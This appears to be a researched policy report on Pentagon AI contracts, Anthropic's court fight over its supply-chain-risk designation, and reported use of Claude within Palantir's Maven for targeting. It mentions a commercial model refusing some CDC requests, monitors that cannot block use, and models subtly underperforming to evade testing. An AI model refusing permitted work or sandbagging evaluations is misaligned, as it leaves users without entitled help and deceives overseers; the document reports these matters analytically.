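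There is also some evidence that the Pentagon wanted the model to refuse less. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that a version of OpenAI's contract released to The Intercept includes a request for "minimal refusal rates", and that a document both sides signed on 6 February appears to accept that version. A government lawyer first confirmed that this was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the final contract omits it. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon at some stage asked for a more compliant model. Mulligan had said that the department was not asking OpenAI to change how its models behave, which may have been true only of the later talks.

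The right to use a model for every lawful purpose may also conflict with the developer's right to block lawful requests. Both sides in the Anthropic talks cared about the wording partly because some people believed that an "all lawful use" term would make such blocking a breach of contract, according to thezvi, who does not endorse that belief. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. It also says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, but that right has become harder to use since President Trump's June memorandum.

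### Does the contract freeze today's rules?

A contract that only follows Pentagon policy would loosen whenever the policy did. OpenAI says its agreement cannot loosen this way because it refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today". Mulligan also says this wording protects against changes the company cannot foresee.

Only the testing clause in the published wording supports this claim. It cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, so OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing requirements would still apply if the directive were revised. The weapons clause is undated and refers to cases where policy "requires human control", which most naturally means the policy in force when someone uses the system. "Applicable law" also normally means current law. The years given for the intelligence statutes, 1947 and 1978, are part of their names, and Congress has amended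 both statutes many times since. thezvi reports that almost all the legal opinions he had seen rejected OpenAI's interpretation, though he thought there was a case for it on the directive.

The full contract might contain a separate clause that fixes the rules as they stood in February 2026. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the contract. The quoted text may also be out of date, since Warren asked the Pentagon in July whether the May agreement used the same language as in February.

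A contract that locked the 2023 directive in place would also lock in its permission for autonomous weapons. The contract would protect OpenAI if the update the president has ordered weakens the directive, but it still wouldn't give OpenAI the ban that its red line describes.

### Can a cloud model be part of an autonomous weapon?

OpenAI's other main argument is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board (edge deployment), and the contract allows only cloud deployment. This makes sense for a small drone in its last seconds of flight, when jamming may have cut its link to the cloud.

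But a language model is least useful in those last seconds before a strike. An unnamed source told The Verge that much of the earlier work, such as identifying and tracking targets, happens on large models in the cloud, according to Glover. Anthropic also thought the cloud condition made no difference because its model would run in the cloud anyway, thezvi reports.

A cloud model can contribute in at least three ways. It can rank targets and send the list to a drone that attacks without a person choosing, which makes the model part of an autonomous weapon wherever the computer is. The link only has to work until the drone has its instructions. The model can also relay orders by turning a commander's sentence into commands for several drones. Or it can write the targeting program, which an engineer then installs on the drone. The cloud condition applies to the model but not to code it has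 written.

OpenAI replies that the contract, existing law, its classifiers and its staff serve as barriers alongside the cloud condition. It says it is "confident" that the Pentagon cannot use its models to power autonomous weapons. The classifiers are the best of these barriers in the cases above because a request to write fire-control code may be easy to recognise, although a request to sort vehicles by importance is not.

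Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that in February 2026 two defence companies working with OpenAI won places in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's technology would translate a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. People familiar with the plan said it would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. One of the bids, from a group led by the American company Applied Intuition, limited OpenAI to "mission control", according to DroneDJ (2026).

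Several defence officials want to keep that division of labour. They told Bloomberg that generative AI should translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour, The Decoder reports. But translation can still affect who dies. If a commander orders drones to attack the launcher beside a bridge and the model produces the coordinates of a lorry beside the bridge, the rest of the system may work correctly and still attack the lorry. An official quoted by the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which runs the contest, said the interface would "directly impact the lethality and effectiveness" of the systems.

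These reports describe plans for a contest and do not show that OpenAI's software has directed an armed swarm. The work they describe also involves defence companies, but the published terms of the February agreement bind only OpenAI and the Pentagon. If a partner used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, the cloud condition would not apply.

Anthropic submitted a proposal to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest during its dispute with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reports that Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review. Google had deleted its ban on weapons a year earlier, so the withdrawal came from its internal procedures, and outsiders could not have predicted it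 from the published principles.

### Google's and xAI's terms

Google's classified agreement followed in April. It permits "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Tom's Hardware reports that under the contract the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The restriction on autonomous weapons expressly includes target selection, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*.

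Google's clause is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, because it covers the choice of targets and applies whether or not another rule requires human control. But the word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon decide how much oversight is enough. Google also accepted that it has no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, and it agreed to adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. OpenAI says it kept control of its own. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called the restrictions "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". More than 600 Google employees signed a letter to Pichai about the classified work. Google has publicly defended the deal by citing logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance, which are a small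 part of what the contract allows.

Less is known about xAI. Engadget reports that Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said xAI and OpenAI had both accepted terms that cite existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms. Lewin called this the compromise that Anthropic had rejected. Biddle found no oversight section in the xAI and Google papers released so far, but this is weak evidence of what the two companies agreed to, because the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

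### How a restriction passes through a contractor

Suppose Anthropic forbids the use of Claude in weapons that strike without human control. While Maven still ran on Claude, Anthropic would have had to pass that ban on to Palantir, and Palantir to the officer using the digital map.

Palantir's commitment to follow Anthropic's usage policy is the easiest to establish, because the California court found that the partners supplying Claude Gov had accepted the policy. If Palantir broke it, Anthropic could complain to Palantir or cut off its access to Claude.

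Palantir then signs its own contract with the Pentagon, to which Anthropic is not a party. The ban binds the Pentagon only if Palantir writes it into that contract or the Pentagon has accepted it from Anthropic directly. Palantir has not published the terms of its contract with Anthropic or with the Pentagon. The two contracts could conflict, since the Pentagon has sought "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts since January. If Palantir agreed to that language for all of Maven, it would be promising the Pentagon more than Anthropic had allowed, and it would have to break one of the contracts when an officer wanted a lawful use that Anthropic forbids.

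The officer must follow orders, military law and Pentagon policy, but has made no commitment to Anthropic and may not know which company's model the software uses. The ban affects the officer's work only if Palantir has built it into the software, for instance by requiring a person to confirm each target, or if the model refuses a request.

Information about a breach of the usage policy has to pass from the officer's unit to Palantir and then to Anthropic. The unit knows what it did, but the records are classified. Palantir may see the traffic without knowing which strike followed, and it has a commercial reason not to accuse its customer. Anthropic may therefore learn about the use from press reports.

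A restriction can also disappear when the contractor changes models. Maven stayed in service after it stopped using Claude, so any limit that existed only in Anthropic's terms no longer applied. Nobody has said publicly whether OpenAI's February agreement covers ChatGPT inside Maven or whether OpenAI and Palantir have a separate contract. If the February agreement applies, OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff should come with the model, but a separate contract would include them only if Palantir agreed to them.

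### What remains unpublished

Neither the Pentagon nor any developer has published a complete classified-network agreement. Warren asked for the full text of all eight agreements, any differences between them, and any terms the Pentagon had offered other companies but not Anthropic. Two months later, in September, The Intercept was still waiting for several of the contracts. Even a list of contracts is hard to compile. Poulson reports in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract with the command in March, visible in the federal procurement database only to logged-in users.

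Audit rights are the most important missing terms. Unless a developer has the right to inspect logs after a strike, it must rely on the customer's answers to judge whether the customer kept its commitments. OpenAI's blacked-out oversight section could allow log inspection, only questions, or something weaker.

There is also no public record of a developer suspending the Pentagon's access, demanding an audit or suing over a forbidden use. Anthropic had not objected to any particular use of Claude by the Pentagon before the dispute, according to thezvi. That could mean the military had respected the limits or that Anthropic could not see enough to object.

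## What the court record shows a developer can see and stop

Developers usually describe their control over military use in press statements, which outsiders cannot check against secret contracts. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced better evidence. The judges had to decide whether the company was a danger to military systems, so both sides filed sworn statements about what it could do to Claude once the military was using it. Anthropic could not read the military's requests, block them or switch the model off.

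### From contract talks to removal

Before the dispute, the Pentagon did not treat Anthropic's restrictions as a security problem. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in her August 2026 order that a Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, with the restrictions already in force. By January 2026, the usage policy for military work permitted offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection, and the foreign intelligence analysis that Anthropic had announced in 2024. It always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

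The dispute began in autumn 2025 with talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic would not give up its two red lines. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months from 4 December.

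Amodei defended the limits largely on technical grounds. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that in mass surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. On 15 January he told Michael that the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing military operations. But the company also said that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", so a more reliable Claude might not have ended the disagreement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

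On 24 February 2026 Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, later described the meeting in an account the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He did not say that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would have little reason to compel supply from a company it considered too dangerous to use.

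Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and told all companies that did business with the military to end any commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that boycott.

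Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March under two procurement laws: 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which dates from 2010, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March and the appeals court dates it to 6 March; either date puts the deadline in early September.

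Anthropic had to sue in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law. It filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March, Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under the 2010 law, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the Pentagon's AI purchases in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that contractors therefore still could not use Claude on defence contracts.

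### What Anthropic could see and change

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov through partner platforms since March 2025. Anthropic trained a model and handed it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor. The cloud companies and the Pentagon then tested the model with prompts that imitated real tasks, compared its answers with a baseline and with people's answers, and decided whether to approve it. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests and only responded to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

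Once the model was running, it did not change. Anthropic could not access it, alter it or shut it down, according to Lin's order. The company could not patch the model, so to update it, Anthropic had to train a new one, which went through the same tests before the Pentagon installed it in place of the old one.

Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts either. The commercial version of Claude has a monitoring system that detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes. Claude Gov's monitor could not block anything or affect the model's answers, and Anthropic could not read its risk scores. The host or the Pentagon presumably could, so the monitor may have helped the military supervise its own staff, but it did not help Anthropic enforce its rules. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

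If a unit had broken the ban on lethal autonomous warfare by connecting Claude's ranked list of vehicles to drones that attacked the top entry automatically, the monitor might have recorded a high score, but nobody at Anthropic would have seen it.

Trained refusals are the one technical safeguard that still works when the developer can see nothing. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its requests, although no one at Anthropic had decided to obstruct the agency. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. So a refusal can stop a government user without the developer knowing about the request, but it can also stop the wrong user, and the developer may then remove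 it at the customer's request.

These facts come mainly from sworn statements by Anthropic's chief science officer and by Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads its public sector business. Lin treated the facts as undisputed, which in this kind of ruling means that the government offered no evidence against them, not that an independent expert inspected the systems. Anthropic had an interest in describing itself as powerless, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disable Claude during a battle. But the Pentagon and its contractors ran the machines, and the department said it was auditing its Anthropic software for intrusions. The department had both a strong motive to contradict the company and the access to do so, but it dropped the accusation instead.

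The sworn statements describe weaker safeguards than Zvi Mowshowitz did when he compared Claude Gov with OpenAI's arrangement. The statements should count for more than his account of the monitor, since the other side could challenge them. The on-site engineers he mentioned are harder to assess. Lin found that Anthropic had no "direct visibility" into the Pentagon's use, but an engineer might still have heard about a project from the people working on it.

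The findings also apply only to Claude Gov on the Pentagon's systems, and not to models that a developer hosts itself.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memorandum that Michael approved on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. The department's regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael was the under secretary for research and engineering, and he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the same time. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI suppliers after a reorganisation, but Lin found that nobody had amended the regulations to allow this.

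Michael mainly warned that if Anthropic thought the military had crossed a red line, it could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He added that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it could contain hidden biases or back doors. Anthropic answered that a model already in use could not drift, and that the company had no way to access it.

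The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael repeated in a sworn statement that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the danger of updates. By the time Lin heard the final arguments, government lawyers had written that the Pentagon's "true concern" was not real-time access but that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version before delivery so that it followed the company's own moral and policy judgements.

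Anthropic answered that the Pentagon tests every version and decides when to install it. Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a tampered model, but that gap in the government's case does not prove that the tests work. Testers would immediately catch a version that openly refused to help with targeting, but would find it much harder to catch one that gave slightly worse answers to a rare kind of request. They can try only a limited number of prompts, and nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads code. This problem applies to every supplier's models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that it distrusted the company.

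Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Lin described this as an offer to make exceptions, and she found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say over operations.

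Both descriptions fit the proposal. An officer who has to phone a company during an attack would reasonably call that an approval role, even if it covered only two uses that Anthropic would otherwise have banned. But Anthropic could not have enforced the arrangement. If the officer had skipped the call, Claude would have kept working and the company could not have seen what happened.

Michael's other complaint about operations was that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports that Anthropic put into the appeals court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working, though he also wrote that the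 contractor's terms clearly permitted the use.

Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use of Claude. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had been asking about the law, morality or whether Claude could do the job. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use.

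The episode shows that a developer in Anthropic's position has to ask about military use of its model because it has no logs to consult. Lin wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions. But the Pentagon treated Anthropic's question as a sign of danger, and the appeals court upheld an exclusion based partly on it, which gives other developers a reason not to ask.

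### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under the 2010 law was unlawful. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it. Lin read the definition as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. A company that openly insists on a contract term does not fit that description. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered milder measures, as the law requires. It could have stopped buying from Anthropic, which had offered to help with the transition.

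She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The same restrictions had been in force for two years while officials praised Claude, and no document in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute had reached the press. Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology and "arrogance" when they announced the measures, and Michael's memorandum listed its hostile conduct "through the press" among the reasons the risk had risen. Michael's "very close" email also counted against the government, as did the government's later talks with Anthropic about using a new model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

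The government weakened its position by arguing that Anthropic might tamper with a future model whatever the contract allowed. By that reasoning, the company would have been just as dangerous if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on 27 February, so its refusal did not make it a risk. Lin took the argument as a concession that signing would not have protected Anthropic. But she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, and she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

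On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The 2018 law is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny, disrupt or manipulate its operation.

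The result depended on the word "manipulate". The majority took it to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and took "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in the case. Anthropic meets these definitions by arranging how Claude works and declining to allow some uses, even if it means no harm. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions but held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not why.

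The majority judges had signalled this approach at the hearing in May. Katsas worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks apply to any large language model. The definition is also hard to limit to Anthropic, since every developer trains its models to do some things and decline others.

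| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (2010) | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (2018) |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Covert, hostile acts such as sabotage | Any arrangement or control of the product that could deny its use |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
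| Lack of advance notice | Violated due process | Lawful or harmless, because Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Milder measures | No sign that the Pentagon considered them | The Pentagon could choose a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings disagree less about the law than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, and a company can meet a broad definition without meeting a narrow one. The courts do disagree about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech but found that this speech had not caused the exclusion.

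Each account of the motive explains some of the evidence. On 24 February Hegseth made a threat that depended on whether Anthropic accepted a contract term, and he carried it out after the company refused, which supports the D.C. Circuit's account. Lin's account better explains the rest of the record, especially the email about a deal the day after the designation and the boycott, since the Pentagon could have just stopped buying Anthropic's products. The courts were also judging different things. Besides a designation, Lin was reviewing the president's order and the boycott, which are the strongest evidence of punishment.

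Henderson's dissent was about the meaning of "manipulate". At the hearing, she told the lawyers she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that a word at the end of a list takes its meaning from the words before it. The list begins with sabotage and malicious functions, so manipulation should mean something similarly subversive and deceptive. She concluded that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is the opposite of her view, probably because a "not" is missing.

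The text partly supports both sides. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs, which suggests that the others might not require malice. But it is hard to sabotage something unintentionally, and the broad reading makes the earlier verbs nearly redundant, since almost anyone who sabotages a product also controls how it works. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when the legislative history indicates that Congress had different threats in mind.

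Henderson's practical objection matters more to other developers. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor willing and able to enforce its restrictions is certain to manipulate the product. She expected whichever company replaced Anthropic to face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking its own designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). No ruling on the petition was known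 by early December, so the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

### Leverage over the next version

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber". Under Lin's findings, too, Anthropic could change Claude on a Pentagon system only by training a replacement. The courts disagreed about whether this influence over new versions made Anthropic a supply chain risk, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible.

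The influence matters because models become outdated quickly, and a unit that keeps an old version soon has a worse model than the public can buy. A developer can withhold the next version, demand better terms for it or train it to refuse more requests.

None of the developer's options works fast enough to affect a strike. If Anthropic had learned on a Monday that a unit was passing Claude's target lists straight to autonomous drones, Claude would still have produced the lists on Tuesday. The company could have complained to the contractor or asked the host to withdraw the model, but both depend on another company's cooperation. It could have gone to court, but a lawsuit takes months. Refusing to supply the next version would have had no effect until the Pentagon wanted to upgrade.

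By then the Pentagon might not need that developer, since it has agreements with eight others for its classified networks. Withholding a model puts pressure on a customer only if rival models are clearly worse or switching to them is slow.

A developer that uses its influence over training also takes a legal risk under the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The Pentagon could argue that a company that trains its model to decline lawful military requests is arranging the product to deny its use, even if the company does so openly. OpenAI says it has kept control over its models' safeguards, and the Pentagon could make the same argument against it if their relationship broke down. No court has yet decided a case about trained refusals alone.

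Developers can still refuse before they sign, as Anthropic did, but refusing can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic's estimates assume a boycott that Lin blocked, so the actual losses were probably smaller, but a smaller company might not have taken that risk.

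Anthropic's refusal of the new terms did not end the military's existing use of Claude either. Under Hegseth's order of 27 February, Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. The military's use declined because the Pentagon had decided to stop, and stopping took months even though the department controlled the machines.

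## What has been reported of commercial models in military operations

The court record shows what Anthropic could do to Claude but contains little about what the military did with it. Press reports give some detail on three operations: the American raid on Caracas in January 2026, the American and Israeli war on Iran that began the next month, and Israel's war in Gaza, during which the Israeli military bought AI services through Microsoft's cloud. There is good evidence that militaries used commercial models in all three, but nobody has publicly shown that a model's output led to a particular strike.

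### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They bombed sites across the capital, and Venezuela's defence ministry said 83 people were killed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US military allegedly used Anthropic AI in Venezuelan president's abduction*. Six weeks later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. The Journal's article, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, does not explain what Claude did. It mentions only that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones.

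No official confirmed the story at the time. The Pentagon declined to comment, Anthropic would not discuss any specific operation, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* then cited an unnamed senior administration official who was arguing for cutting Anthropic off. The official treated Claude's use in the raid as fact while complaining that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about it. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters.

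The lawsuits later produced better evidence. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote, under his own name, that the contractor's terms permitted the use the executive had asked about, which suggests that the military had used Claude. The D.C. Circuit also stated in its order of 8 April that the department began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, as reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). That passage does not name the operations.

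So Claude probably had some part in the raid, but its role is unknown. An analyst might have used it to translate intercepted messages, to summarise reports on Maduro's guards or to help choose which sites to bomb. The first two would be ordinary intelligence work, while the third would put Claude in the targeting step of the kill chain. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026), a summary of the Wall Street Journal's article, refers to "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing, but the original article does not mention this. It is also unclear which software the military used. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* reports that sources told the Washington Post it was the same platform as in Iran, whereas CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* refers only to an unspecified Palantir system.

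Anthropic's military partners had accepted a looser policy than its public rules, which prohibit using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance. Several reports cited the public rules, and so made the raid look like a breach. No one has reported that the raid crossed either of Anthropic's two red lines.

### Claude inside Maven

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February, the day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, confirmed in March that the department was using Anthropic products in operations in Iran and said it would need more than a month to start moving off them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

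Most of the detail comes from unnamed sources. Three people familiar with Palantir's Maven Smart System told the Washington Post that the system, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time. Two of them said that most parts of the military used the combination daily, according to *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), an account of the Post's report in the Pakistani newspaper The News. The Post also reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets and supplied their coordinates. The Guardian reported that the system recommends weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike (The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*).

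These descriptions cover Maven as a whole, and Claude was only one part of it. Maven puts data from many sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 sources in 2024, according to CSIS. Vision models search satellite and drone images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. A user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and send the order from the same screen.

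Users reached Claude through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to Maven. It lets users ask questions about documents they upload, set up assistants that draw on the military's own information, and build new functions without writing code. CSIS bases this account partly on unpublished Palantir documentation and public demonstrations, so it is good evidence of what users could do with Claude but not of what they did in Iran.

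| Kill chain step | What Maven reportedly does | What is reported of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Vision models label objects in satellite and drone images | They can look for patterns in thousands of detections, a former Maven technology chief says |
| Fix | Supplies coordinates | No specific role reported |
| Track | Shows live video and other data on one map | No specific role reported |
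| Target | Suggests and ranks targets, matches weapons to them | Disputed |
| Engage | Passes on the user's strike order | No connection to weapons, a former Pentagon official says |
| Assess | Shows the effects of the strike | This function is older than language models |

Accounts differ on how much Claude contributed to targeting. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) calls it an add-on that Maven could work without. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article describes Claude as an interface that helps Maven's other models and modules work together and does not directly recommend targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Claude sits on top of existing software and cannot set off a weapon. But according to CSIS, an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency,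 which analyses satellite imagery, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster.

Both descriptions could be accurate, because an interface can save a lot of time without making any decisions. The distinction between an interface and a source of recommendations is also less clear than it sounds. Suppose an officer asks which of forty missile launchers to hit first, and Claude combines the scores from three other programs into one ranked answer. Claude has then given the officer a recommendation, even though it did not detect the launchers or calculate the scores.

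### A thousand targets in a day

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, the most quoted figure of the campaign. CSIS says this is ten times what was possible before Maven. But the number also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were within range and how many targets planners had prepared before the war. Joshi says intelligence staff build databases of thousands of possible targets in advance. The figure therefore doesn't measure Claude's contribution, or even Maven's.

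Older evidence suggests that much of Maven's speed does not come from Claude. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Palantir and Anthropic did not announce that Claude was on classified networks until November 2024, so other parts of Maven must account for most or all of that gain.

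Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, RTÉ reports. The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons that have passed a review, so Defense One's claim that Pentagon policy requires people to select every target is too strong as a general statement. But none of the reporting on Iran describes Claude choosing a target and attacking it without a person.

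The quality of the human review is much harder to judge, because the military has not published how long officers spent on each suggestion or how many they rejected. A thousand strikes in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had far longer for each, because many teams work at once and much of the checking happens before a war. Whether an officer studies the evidence for an hour or approves whatever is at the top of the list, a human makes the final decision, so neither practice breaks a ban on autonomous weapons.

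### The school in Minab

A Tomahawk missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed 175 people, Defense One reports. People soon suspected that AI was involved. A local American news site quoted a Pentagon logistics programmer who said the department had built a Claude-based system into many of its core operational decisions over the past year. This statement describes the department in general and does not connect Claude to this target.

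The Pentagon's preliminary investigation pointed to outdated data. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian military base next door but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change, so its database, which people were supposed to keep up to date, still listed the school as a military target about a decade later.

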